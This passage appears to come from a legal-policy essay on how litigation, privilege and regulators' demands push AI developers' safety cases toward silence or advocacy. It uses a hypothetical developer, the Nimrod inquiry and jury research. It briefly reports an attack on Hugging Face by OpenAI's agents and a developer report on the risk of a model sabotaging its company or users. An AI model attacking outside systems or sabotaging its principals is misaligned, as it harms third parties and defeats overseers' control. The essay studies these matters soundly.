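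Courts have moved quickly when the facts were narrow. In April 2026, a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had already suspended his account. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it locked for several weeks and to give her lawyers his chat logs. The judge didn't need to assess the model's overall safety to decide what to do about one user's account.

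A judge could end a misuse case on foreseeability without reading any safety evidence. Foreseeability is the main issue in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company wants the case dismissed, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiff will presumably look for documents in which OpenAI discussed violent users. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable concept" and expect states to differ on misuse, as they have over gun manufacturers' liability for shootings.

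The broadest challenge to a developer's safety claims came on October 14, 2026, when eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and also allege that it repeatedly released models without enough testing. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida filed a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states may consider many of the same claims in parallel.

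These suits may be easier for courts than an ordinary negligence case, because a court can decide whether a company misled the public by comparing what it advertised with what its own tests showed, without knowing the true probability of harm. But nine courts could reach different conclusions from the same test results, and many of the cases may settle first, as most viable tort claims do. Through early December 2026, no published ruling in the chatbot suits appears to have decided whether a developer's safety evidence was admissible or good enough.

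### Neutral experts, earlier review and specialist courts

A federal judge who distrusts the parties' experts can appoint another under Rule 706. The parties normally pay the expert, and both sides can question the expert before and during the trial. Judges rarely appoint their own experts. Only about a fifth of those who answered a Federal Judicial Center survey in the early 1990s had ever done so.

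The most ambitious attempt came in the litigation over silicone breast implants, in which thousands of women blamed the implants for diseases of the immune system. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists from different fields to review the research. They reported in 1998 that the research didn't show that implants caused the diseases. By then Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, had been in bankruptcy for three years.

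A panel like Pointer's would help with biased experts in an AI case if the judge could find qualified people without close ties to the developers. It would help less with missing evidence. Pointer's scientists could draw on published studies that compared women with and without implants, but an AI panel asked whether Marlow's risk was above one in 16,000 would find no comparable studies and could only say whether the safety case was well argued.

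An independent review before release could produce better evidence, because the reviewer can ask for more tests while the developer still has time to run them. In the earlier example, a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw made the $400,000 safeguard necessary. Suppose a reviewer has Marlow repeat its exercises with tools, and the results lower the estimated chance to 2 percent. The overall risk falls to about one in 50,000 and the safeguard would prevent only about $130,000 of harm a year, so Marlow can reasonably leave it out. If the new tests go badly, Marlow learns this before anyone is hurt.

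The reviewer's report would also help a later court, since the reviewer would have written it before the harm and not for one side of a lawsuit. If a government body wrote the report after a legally authorized investigation, the federal hearsay exception for public records could apply. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), a suit over the crash of a Navy training plane, the Supreme Court held that this exception can cover an investigator's conclusions as well as the facts. A private certification body's report would need the hearsay exception for business records, or the reviewer would have to testify.

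Earlier review also has weaknesses. The Nimrod safety case was flawed even though it had an independent adviser. Buhl and colleagues say developers and regulators still have to build the capacity to review frontier safety cases, and Frazier, writing in AI Frontiers, warns of a shortage of qualified independent auditors. Jurors who hear that an expert approved the model may also give too little thought to what the expert checked.

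A specialist tribunal would replace the jury with people who see many similar cases. In the federal vaccine injury program, for example, officials called special masters decide claims without a jury, and a fund pays the successful ones. To handle more than 5,000 claims that vaccines had caused autism, they heard a few test cases in detail. Expertise made the process more consistent but not quick. The claims began to accumulate in 2002, and the first decisions, which rejected the link, came in 2009.

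The vaccine program also doesn't decide whether a manufacturer took reasonable care, which is the question a safety case is supposed to answer. Claimants only have to prove that a vaccine injured them. A tribunal that decided negligence claims against AI developers without a jury would face a constitutional obstacle, because the Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in most federal damages suits, and most state constitutions have a similar guarantee. Congress could avoid this obstacle by creating a compensation fund like the vaccine program's, but safety cases would be of little use if the fund paid regardless of fault.

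California's coordination of the ChatGPT suits provides some of the same benefit without a new institution. One judge can learn the technology once, manage discovery for all the cases and rule consistently on which experts may testify, and the parties keep their right to a jury. Of the changes to the courts themselves, this is the most practical for frontier developers, and it is already under way. But it works best when many people suffer similar injuries. A lawsuit over a single catastrophe like Marlow's blackout might go to a judge who has never seen a safety case.

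## Whether lawsuits would make safety cases defensive or incomplete

Developers know that a plaintiff's best evidence of carelessness usually comes from their own files, which the plaintiff's lawyers could get in discovery. A developer might therefore avoid looking for a risk, or avoid writing down what it found (*silence*). It might also write its safety case as a legal defense, and stop looking for danger once the defense is convincing (*advocacy*). The same document can have both problems, but they need separate treatment because several remedies for one make the other worse.

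### The incentive not to look

Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that companies that fear liability could investigate and document risks too little, because the record might help a plaintiff prove negligence. They give no example of a developer doing this.

Suppose Marlow, the hypothetical developer, is deciding whether to spend $200,000 on testing its model with hacking tools attached. There is a 20 percent chance that the tools make the model dangerous. If they do, there is a 5 percent chance of a $500 million attack, which a $10 million fix would prevent. If Marlow never runs the test, victims of an attack would win only 30 percent of the time, because they would struggle to prove that it should have known. Skipping the test then costs Marlow, in millions of dollars of expected damages,

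$$0.2 \times 0.05 \times 0.3 \times 500 = 1.5$$

while running the test and fixing what it finds costs

$$0.2 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2.2$$

Marlow is better off not running the test, even though the test and the fix would prevent $5 million of expected harm. Testing becomes the better choice if victims win more than 44 percent of suits against a developer that never ran the test. Courts can raise the victims' success rate by treating the failure to test as careless in itself. Strict liability raises it further, because Marlow pays whether or not it knew of the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore suggest strict liability for certain risks as one solution.

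In this example Marlow fixes what it finds, so the test leaves no damaging record of an ignored danger. A written record is a greater threat to a developer that finds a risk and leaves it alone, even though leaving it alone is sometimes the right decision. If the fix cost $30 million, Hand's formula would not require it, because the expected harm from the dangerous model is $25 million (5 percent of $500 million). A jury that applied the formula would clear Marlow, but real jurors may not reason that way.

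### What jurors do with a cost-benefit analysis

In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested this by asking almost 500 people eligible for jury service to each consider a car accident. The scenarios differed in whether and how the manufacturer had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the risk.

Companies that had done the analysis faced punitive damages more often. A sound analysis showing that the improvement wasn't worth its cost didn't protect them. A company that took safety more seriously by putting a higher value on each life, as government agencies do, received a larger penalty. Jurors seem to have used that value as a starting point for the award.

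Viscusi points to similar results in real trials. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over severe burns to people in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had compared fire risks with the cost of design changes. An engineer's memo from 1973 had assumed up to 500 deaths a year, valued each at $200,000 and spread the total over 41 million cars:

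$$\frac{500 \times 200{,}000}{41{,}000{,}000} \approx 2.4$$

That is about $2.40 a car. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

In another case, a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after a six-year-old was thrown from a minivan and killed when its rear door opened. A stronger latch would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle. Viscusi thinks jurors compare the 50 cents with the death of a particular child, when they should compare the cost across all vehicles with all the deaths the latch would prevent. An appeals court threw out the punitive award in 2001.

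Robert MacCoun, who studies juries, was not surprised by the experiment. In his published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, he recalls the outrage when the public learned that Ford had used a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 safety alteration to its Pinto. Companies had reason to fear such analyses long before any experiment.

The experiment is limited because respondents answered a survey, without witnesses or a real defendant. Deliberation might not have made them more lenient, since other mock-jury studies found that deliberation increased awards. But in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the US Supreme Court declined to rely on a body of such research, including a book Viscusi co-wrote, because Exxon had partly funded the research.

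Viscusi's later work suggests that the penalty for analysis isn't fixed. *Punitive Damages*, a follow-up, found that awards varied with how the analysis was presented at trial. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* compared jurors with state judges and found that judges made fewer errors about risk. Jurors' errors in applying negligence rules were worst for unlikely but very costly accidents, the kind that frontier safety cases mostly address.

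The finding applies much more directly to a memo comparing the cost of a safeguard with the deaths it might prevent than to a safety case arguing only that risk is below a threshold, because the safety case doesn't put a price on lives. Fear of juries therefore gives developers a reason to leave out the burden of precautions, which is the part of Hand's formula that safety cases already tend to omit.

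The possibility that a jury would punish a company for doing a cost-benefit analysis gives Marlow little excuse in the blackout case, where managers rejected a precaution that was worth its cost by their own figures. A jury would be punishing them for that bad decision, not for the analysis.

General Motors is a real-world example of employees leaving safety discussions unrecorded. In 2014 it recalled millions of cars because a faulty ignition switch could cut the engine and disable the airbags. The federal road safety regulator then published a 2008 company training presentation that told employees to avoid dozens of words, including "defect" and "deathtrap". Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any, though none of them could name a lawyer who had told them so.

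In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), Viscusi traced GM's failure to think systematically about safety to the courts' hostile treatment of risk analyses. That explanation is probably too simple, because Valukas also blamed engineers who didn't understand how their own car worked and committees that passed the problem along. Still, the missing notes show that employees can stop taking notes because of a rumor about what lawyers want, even if no one has told them to.

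### Legal privilege and AI testing

A developer can also write things down and try to keep the documents from plaintiffs, mainly through two protections in American law. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with consultants a lawyer hires to help give that advice. *Work-product immunity* covers material prepared in anticipation of litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts from disclosure. If Marlow's model shut down a simulated power grid, the engineer who saw it must say so when asked under oath, even if the report is privileged.

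Marlow would have a more plausible claim of privilege if its law firm hired outside testers, directed their work and received their report. The law firm DLA Piper has marketed "legal red teaming" for AI, which combines attempts to make a system misbehave with legal advice. Having lawyers direct the testing may work for a narrow question, such as whether a chatbot breaks lending law. It is less likely to work for the tests a developer runs before every release, because the developer needs them to decide whether to release the model and would run them even if nobody could sue.

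Courts have also been reluctant to create a special privilege for candid self-criticism. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect them. It reasoned that companies rarely cut back routine safety reviews for fear of legal discovery, since the reviews help to avoid lawsuits. This directly answers van der Merwe and colleagues, but the judges relied on their sense of how companies behave and had no data.

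As a developer, Marlow can't show a jury its safety case and also claim that the document is privileged, and if it shows the safety case, it may have to disclose related material. Marlow therefore has a reason to keep a reassuring safety case in its ordinary files and send worrying findings to its lawyers. If it did so, the safety case would look complete to anyone who didn't know about those findings.

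The best evidence of what privilege does to technical work comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. After a data breach, the hacked company usually puts a law firm in charge, and the law firm hires the investigators. The interviews showed that lawyers frequently

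- tell investigators not to recommend improvements to the company's defenses;
- restrict direct contact between the investigators and the company;
- insist on investigators who don't already know the company's network;
- limit which employees see the conclusions.

The lawyers also routinely refuse to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing. Each of these steps strengthens the claim that the investigation is legal work, but also makes it harder for the company to learn how to prevent the next breach.

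Hiring an investigator through lawyers does not always protect the report from disclosure. In 2019 a hacker stole the data of 100 million customers of Capital One, an American bank. The bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant under an agreement that put the lawyers in charge, but in 2020 a court ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, had first paid for the investigation from a business budget, and had given the report to about fifty employees and four regulators. A lawyer reading that decision would advise the next client to share less, so uncertain protection can cause more secrecy than either reliable privilege or no privilege.

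The interviews show how these practices work and why lawyers adopt them, but can't show how common they are or how many later breaches they caused. Some interviewees also had grievances, since insurers want the documents that lawyers withhold.

For frontier AI, the study is most relevant to investigations of incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because lawsuits are likely after an incident and a law firm can plausibly take charge. It is less relevant to testing during development. Engineers need the results at once to fix the model, and sending them through a lawyer first would slow the company's main business.

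Technology companies have nonetheless tried to route research on harm through their lawyers. In October 2025 a District of Columbia judge ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold communications in which its lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers. The judge applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. Meta denied that its lawyers had acted improperly.

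Evidence from hospitals, however, shows that organizations can be candid about errors despite the threat of lawsuits. The law professor Joanna Schwartz surveyed more than 400 hospital staff who handle risk, claims and quality for *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013). Many hospitals had become more open about errors and used lawsuits to find weaknesses in care. State laws shield much of what hospitals write when they review their own mistakes, but frontier developers have no such protection. It is unclear how much that protection contributed to the hospitals' openness.

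### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Regulators, as well as private plaintiffs, can demand safety records. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Citing a person familiar with the subpoenas, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC reportedly sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had sent the subpoenas, but CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* quotes no text from them.

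Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, also reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

The FTC investigates unfair and deceptive practices, and it doesn't have to wait for an injured person to sue. It can compare what a company told the public about safety with what its staff wrote. A developer can narrow any gap by making more modest public claims or by writing less in private, so developers would have some incentive to say less about safety even if a safe harbor blocked every tort claim.

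No public account of the demands mentions safety cases by name, and there is no evidence yet that the demands have changed how developers keep records. They came too late to do that, and destroying documents after receiving a demand would be a serious offense.

### The Nimrod safety case

Advocacy can ruin a safety case even when nobody fears a lawsuit. The fullest account of how this happens is *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into a fire that killed all 14 people aboard a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane over Afghanistan.

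Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had designed the Nimrod, wrote the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2004. A Ministry of Defence project team completed the third in 2005, with the defense research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

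BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open", meaning it had not shown they were under control, and more than 30 percent "unclassified". Hazard H73, which concerned the hot air duct that started the fire, was both open and unclassified.

Haddon-Cave's *Review* found that at handover meetings in 2004 BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team signed off BAE's reports without reading them carefully, and later rated the fire risk as tolerable. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

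The Nimrod safety case contained errors that people who worked on the plane could have corrected. The Military Aviation Authority, which now regulates British military flying, describes them in its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*. The safety case described fire detection and suppression equipment that the compartment did not have. It assumed that crews used the duct only while starting the engines, but they used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in the late 1980s. Few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that the safety case existed.

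According to Haddon-Cave, three organizations let the flawed safety case through mainly because they all assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. They thought they were documenting something they already knew. BAE Systems also rushed the work, and the ministry was cutting costs and reorganizing. In a 2009 statement, BAE accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologized.

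In this explanation, deadlines, cost cuts and a customer who wanted a signature were enough to turn the Nimrod safety case into advocacy. Fear of litigation played no part, so the Nimrod is not evidence that lawsuits cause advocacy. Lawsuits might even have helped, because a plaintiff's lawyer who obtained BAE's reports would soon have asked how many hazards were still open, which nobody at the handover meetings did.

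Some of the causes don't apply to frontier AI. A developer that replaces its models within months can't point to 30 years of service, but it can reason that the last model caused no disaster and the new one is only slightly better. A release date also creates pressure to get the safety case signed. Developers tend to write safety cases late, too. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, coined the term "apologetic safety case" for one that makes excuses for a finished product because redesigning it would cost too much. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists this among the traps to avoid. A developer that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training could easily make the same mistake.

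### Leveson on confirmation bias

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the task of showing a system is safe itself biases engineers, because people look for evidence that supports the conclusion they have set out to reach. Engineers given this task will collect evidence of safety and read doubtful results generously. Leveson prefers hazard analysis, which asks engineers from the start of the design to show how the system could kill someone and so leads them to collect different evidence.

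People often test a belief by looking for evidence that confirms it. In 1960 Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Most proposed sets that fitted the first rule they guessed, such as ascending even numbers. Only six found the real rule, any three ascending numbers, without first announcing a wrong one. Similarly, if Marlow believes its model is too weak to attack a power grid, it may run the hacking exercises most likely to confirm that.

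Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one includes arguments against its own claims, which the "defeaters" in the template by Goemans and colleagues are meant to provide. This is a fair answer to the claim that safety cases must be biased, but it doesn't show that engineers facing a release deadline will look hard for defeaters. Nobody appears to have run an experiment in which one team writes a safety case for a system with known faults and another does a hazard analysis of the same system.

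Lawsuits could strengthen the bias by involving lawyers in writing safety cases. A defense lawyer's job is to present the client's conduct in the best light, and a lawyer who edits a safety case before release will probably remove sentences that a plaintiff could quote.

### When courts accept the form for the substance

How much a developer gains from writing a safety case as advocacy depends on whether courts recognize it as advocacy. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and four colleagues studied a related question in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. For each opinion, they recorded whether the judge mentioned the employer's formal structures, such as a grievance procedure or an anti-discrimination policy, whether the judge treated them as relevant, and whether the judge *deferred* to them.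 A judge deferred by inferring fair treatment from the structures' existence without asking whether they worked.

Judges deferred more often as the period went on. They were more likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout and when the legal theory required them to assess something about the employer that they could not observe directly.

The study did not measure whether the employers had discriminated, so it can't show how often the deference was mistaken. Other research suggests that such structures are weak evidence that an employer doesn't discriminate. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces and found that diversity training did little to increase the number of women and Black people in management, while making particular people responsible for the result did more.

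Edelman's conditions fit some AI suits well, such as one by a grieving family, because a judge can't observe whether a developer's safety process works and the family has far less power than the company. They fit poorly when the plaintiff is, for example, a group of state attorneys general or a large electric utility. Edelman's team studied judges, but a jury usually decides whether a developer was careless. Judges can still end a case before a jury hears it, and they would have more reason to defer if a statute attached a presumption of care to a safety document.

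### Do developers' published reports match their practice?

There is little evidence from frontier developers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their voluntary safety commitments to the White House, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was a little over half the available points, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A low score could mean either poor practice or good practice that the company did not disclose.

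Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies, reviewed the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published on their tests for dangerous abilities. He concluded in June 2025 that most of the reports did not explain why the results showed that the models were safe. This looks like advocacy, since the companies stated a reassuring conclusion without the argument needed to support it.

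In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only for models that could also act alone over long periods. Outsiders could spot the possible mismatch only because OpenAI had published both the framework and a document about the model, and they could not settle the dispute without seeing internal documents.

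No published study appears to have compared a frontier developer's risk reports with its internal test results and messages. The FTC and the plaintiffs in the chatbot suits may be the first outsiders able to attempt that comparison.

### Six remedies

Most of the remedies on offer act mainly on one distortion, and each has a side effect.

| Remedy | Effect on silence | Effect on advocacy |
|---|---|---|
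| Mandatory testing and record-keeping | Reduces it for listed risks | May worsen it through box-ticking |
| Penalties for false statements | May worsen it | Reduces plain falsehoods |
| Whistleblower protection | Reduces it, unless companies tell fewer staff | Reduces it if staff can read the safety case |
| Independent review | May worsen it if sharing a finding exposes it | Reduces it if the reviewer runs tests |
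| Required section on contrary evidence | May worsen it | Reduces it |
| Limits on using candid records in court | Reduces it | May worsen it |

**Mandatory testing and record-keeping** would most directly discourage developers from staying silent about risks. In the example at the start, Marlow saved only $700,000 by not testing its model with tools. A legal duty to run the test would change its decision if the expected penalty for skipping it exceeded $700,000. SB 1047's retention and audit duties would have worked this way, and the federal government has since moved toward compulsory reporting. Curi reports that a White House task force announced in October 2026 that AI companies must notify it of incidents immediately and remedy them.

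A duty of this kind covers only the tests and incidents its drafters thought of. It can also encourage developers to write safety cases as advocacy. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases written only for compliance followed the same mechanical format and gave the customer the answer it wanted. Legislators can limit this by requiring developers to keep raw results and records of failed tests, which are harder to slant than a narrative.

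**Penalties for false statements** would have suited BAE's conduct at the handover meetings. California's SB 53 already forbids large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Such a rule is harder to apply to a safety case's conclusion, because "safe enough" is partly an opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a securities case, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a company's share offering can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. By the same logic, a developer could be liable for calling a model safe without mentioning that it had tested only the version without tools.

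Making executives sign a statement under threat of a penalty also discourages disclosure. An executive faces less legal risk by knowing less, and lawyers will make the wording vaguer. Requiring the signatory to list what they read and checked, as SB 1047 would have done, makes ignorance less useful as protection.

Whistleblower protection helps with both distortions because an employee can reveal a risk that nobody wrote down or contradict a safety case that left it out. It also doesn't require a court to judge the technical argument in advance. But employees can only report what they know. At the Nimrod's base, the mechanics knew about the fuel leaks but had never heard of the document that called leaks improbable. A developer that wanted to limit whistleblowing could likewise keep its engineers from seeing its safety case, much as breach lawyers restrict who sees an investigator's conclusions.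 Protection works best if the staff who test a model have a right to read what the company writes about their tests. It should also cover contractors, who do much of the outside testing.

Independent review is the usual remedy for advocacy in safety cases, and the Nimrod safety case had it. But the independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved reports it hadn't read, which made matters worse by giving the ministry confidence in them. Haddon-Cave found that audits of safety cases generally checked the process and not the substance.

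Anthropic provides a more encouraging example. In October 2025 it published a report on the risk that one of its models might sabotage the company or its users. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report with access to material left out of the public version. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning, and published its objections. This was a pilot on one model by a willing company, so it shows only that such a review is possible.

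Outside review can lead a developer to say less if it fears that anything it shares will end up in court. Giving a privileged report to a reviewer may forfeit the privilege, which is one reason lawyers handling data breaches refuse to share their reports with insurers. A reviewer who can run new tests depends less on what the developer chooses to share.

A required section on contrary evidence directly addresses Leveson's objection, and the psychological evidence for it is good. In a 1984 study, Lord, Lepper and Preston had people with strong views judge research on the death penalty. Asking them to be fair and unbiased did little, but asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite largely corrected the bias. Haddon-Cave wanted something similar when he recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to stop authors from assuming safety, but the ministry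 kept the old name.

Plaintiffs would read a safety case's section on weaknesses first, so developers might fill it with generalities, as companies do when they list risks for investors. They might also avoid tests that could reveal weaknesses they would have to report. Specific questions would make it harder to answer in generalities. A developer could have to state its worst test result, every unresolved hazard and what finding would change its conclusion. In the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, one line accurately stating the share of hazards still open might have stopped the handover.

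**Limits on using candid records in court** most directly address why developers stay silent, because a developer has little to fear from a memo that no jury will see. Viscusi proposed legal protection for product risk analyses in 2015. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege for responses to cyberattacks that would not depend on hiring lawyers, and separate reforms to make companies share more information about breaches. In medicine, a 2005 federal law already protects error analyses that hospitals send to approved safety organizations, but leaves patients' original records open to discovery.

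Broad protection for these records would make it easier for developers to use safety cases as advocacy. Marlow could show the jury its polished safety case while keeping out the engineer's memo and the managers' estimate, and the man injured in the blackout would lose his best evidence. At a minimum, a developer that relies on its safety case in court should lose protection for the records that contradict it.

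A narrower rule would address the problem Viscusi identified without hiding evidence from the jury. Jurors would see the memo and decide whether Marlow's choice was reasonable, but they could not award punitive damages merely because Marlow had weighed money against lives. Telling jurors this might not be enough, since mock jurors often ignore instructions about punitive damages. Other states could copy Kansas's simpler approach, in which the jury decides whether a defendant deserves punitive damages and the judge sets the amount.
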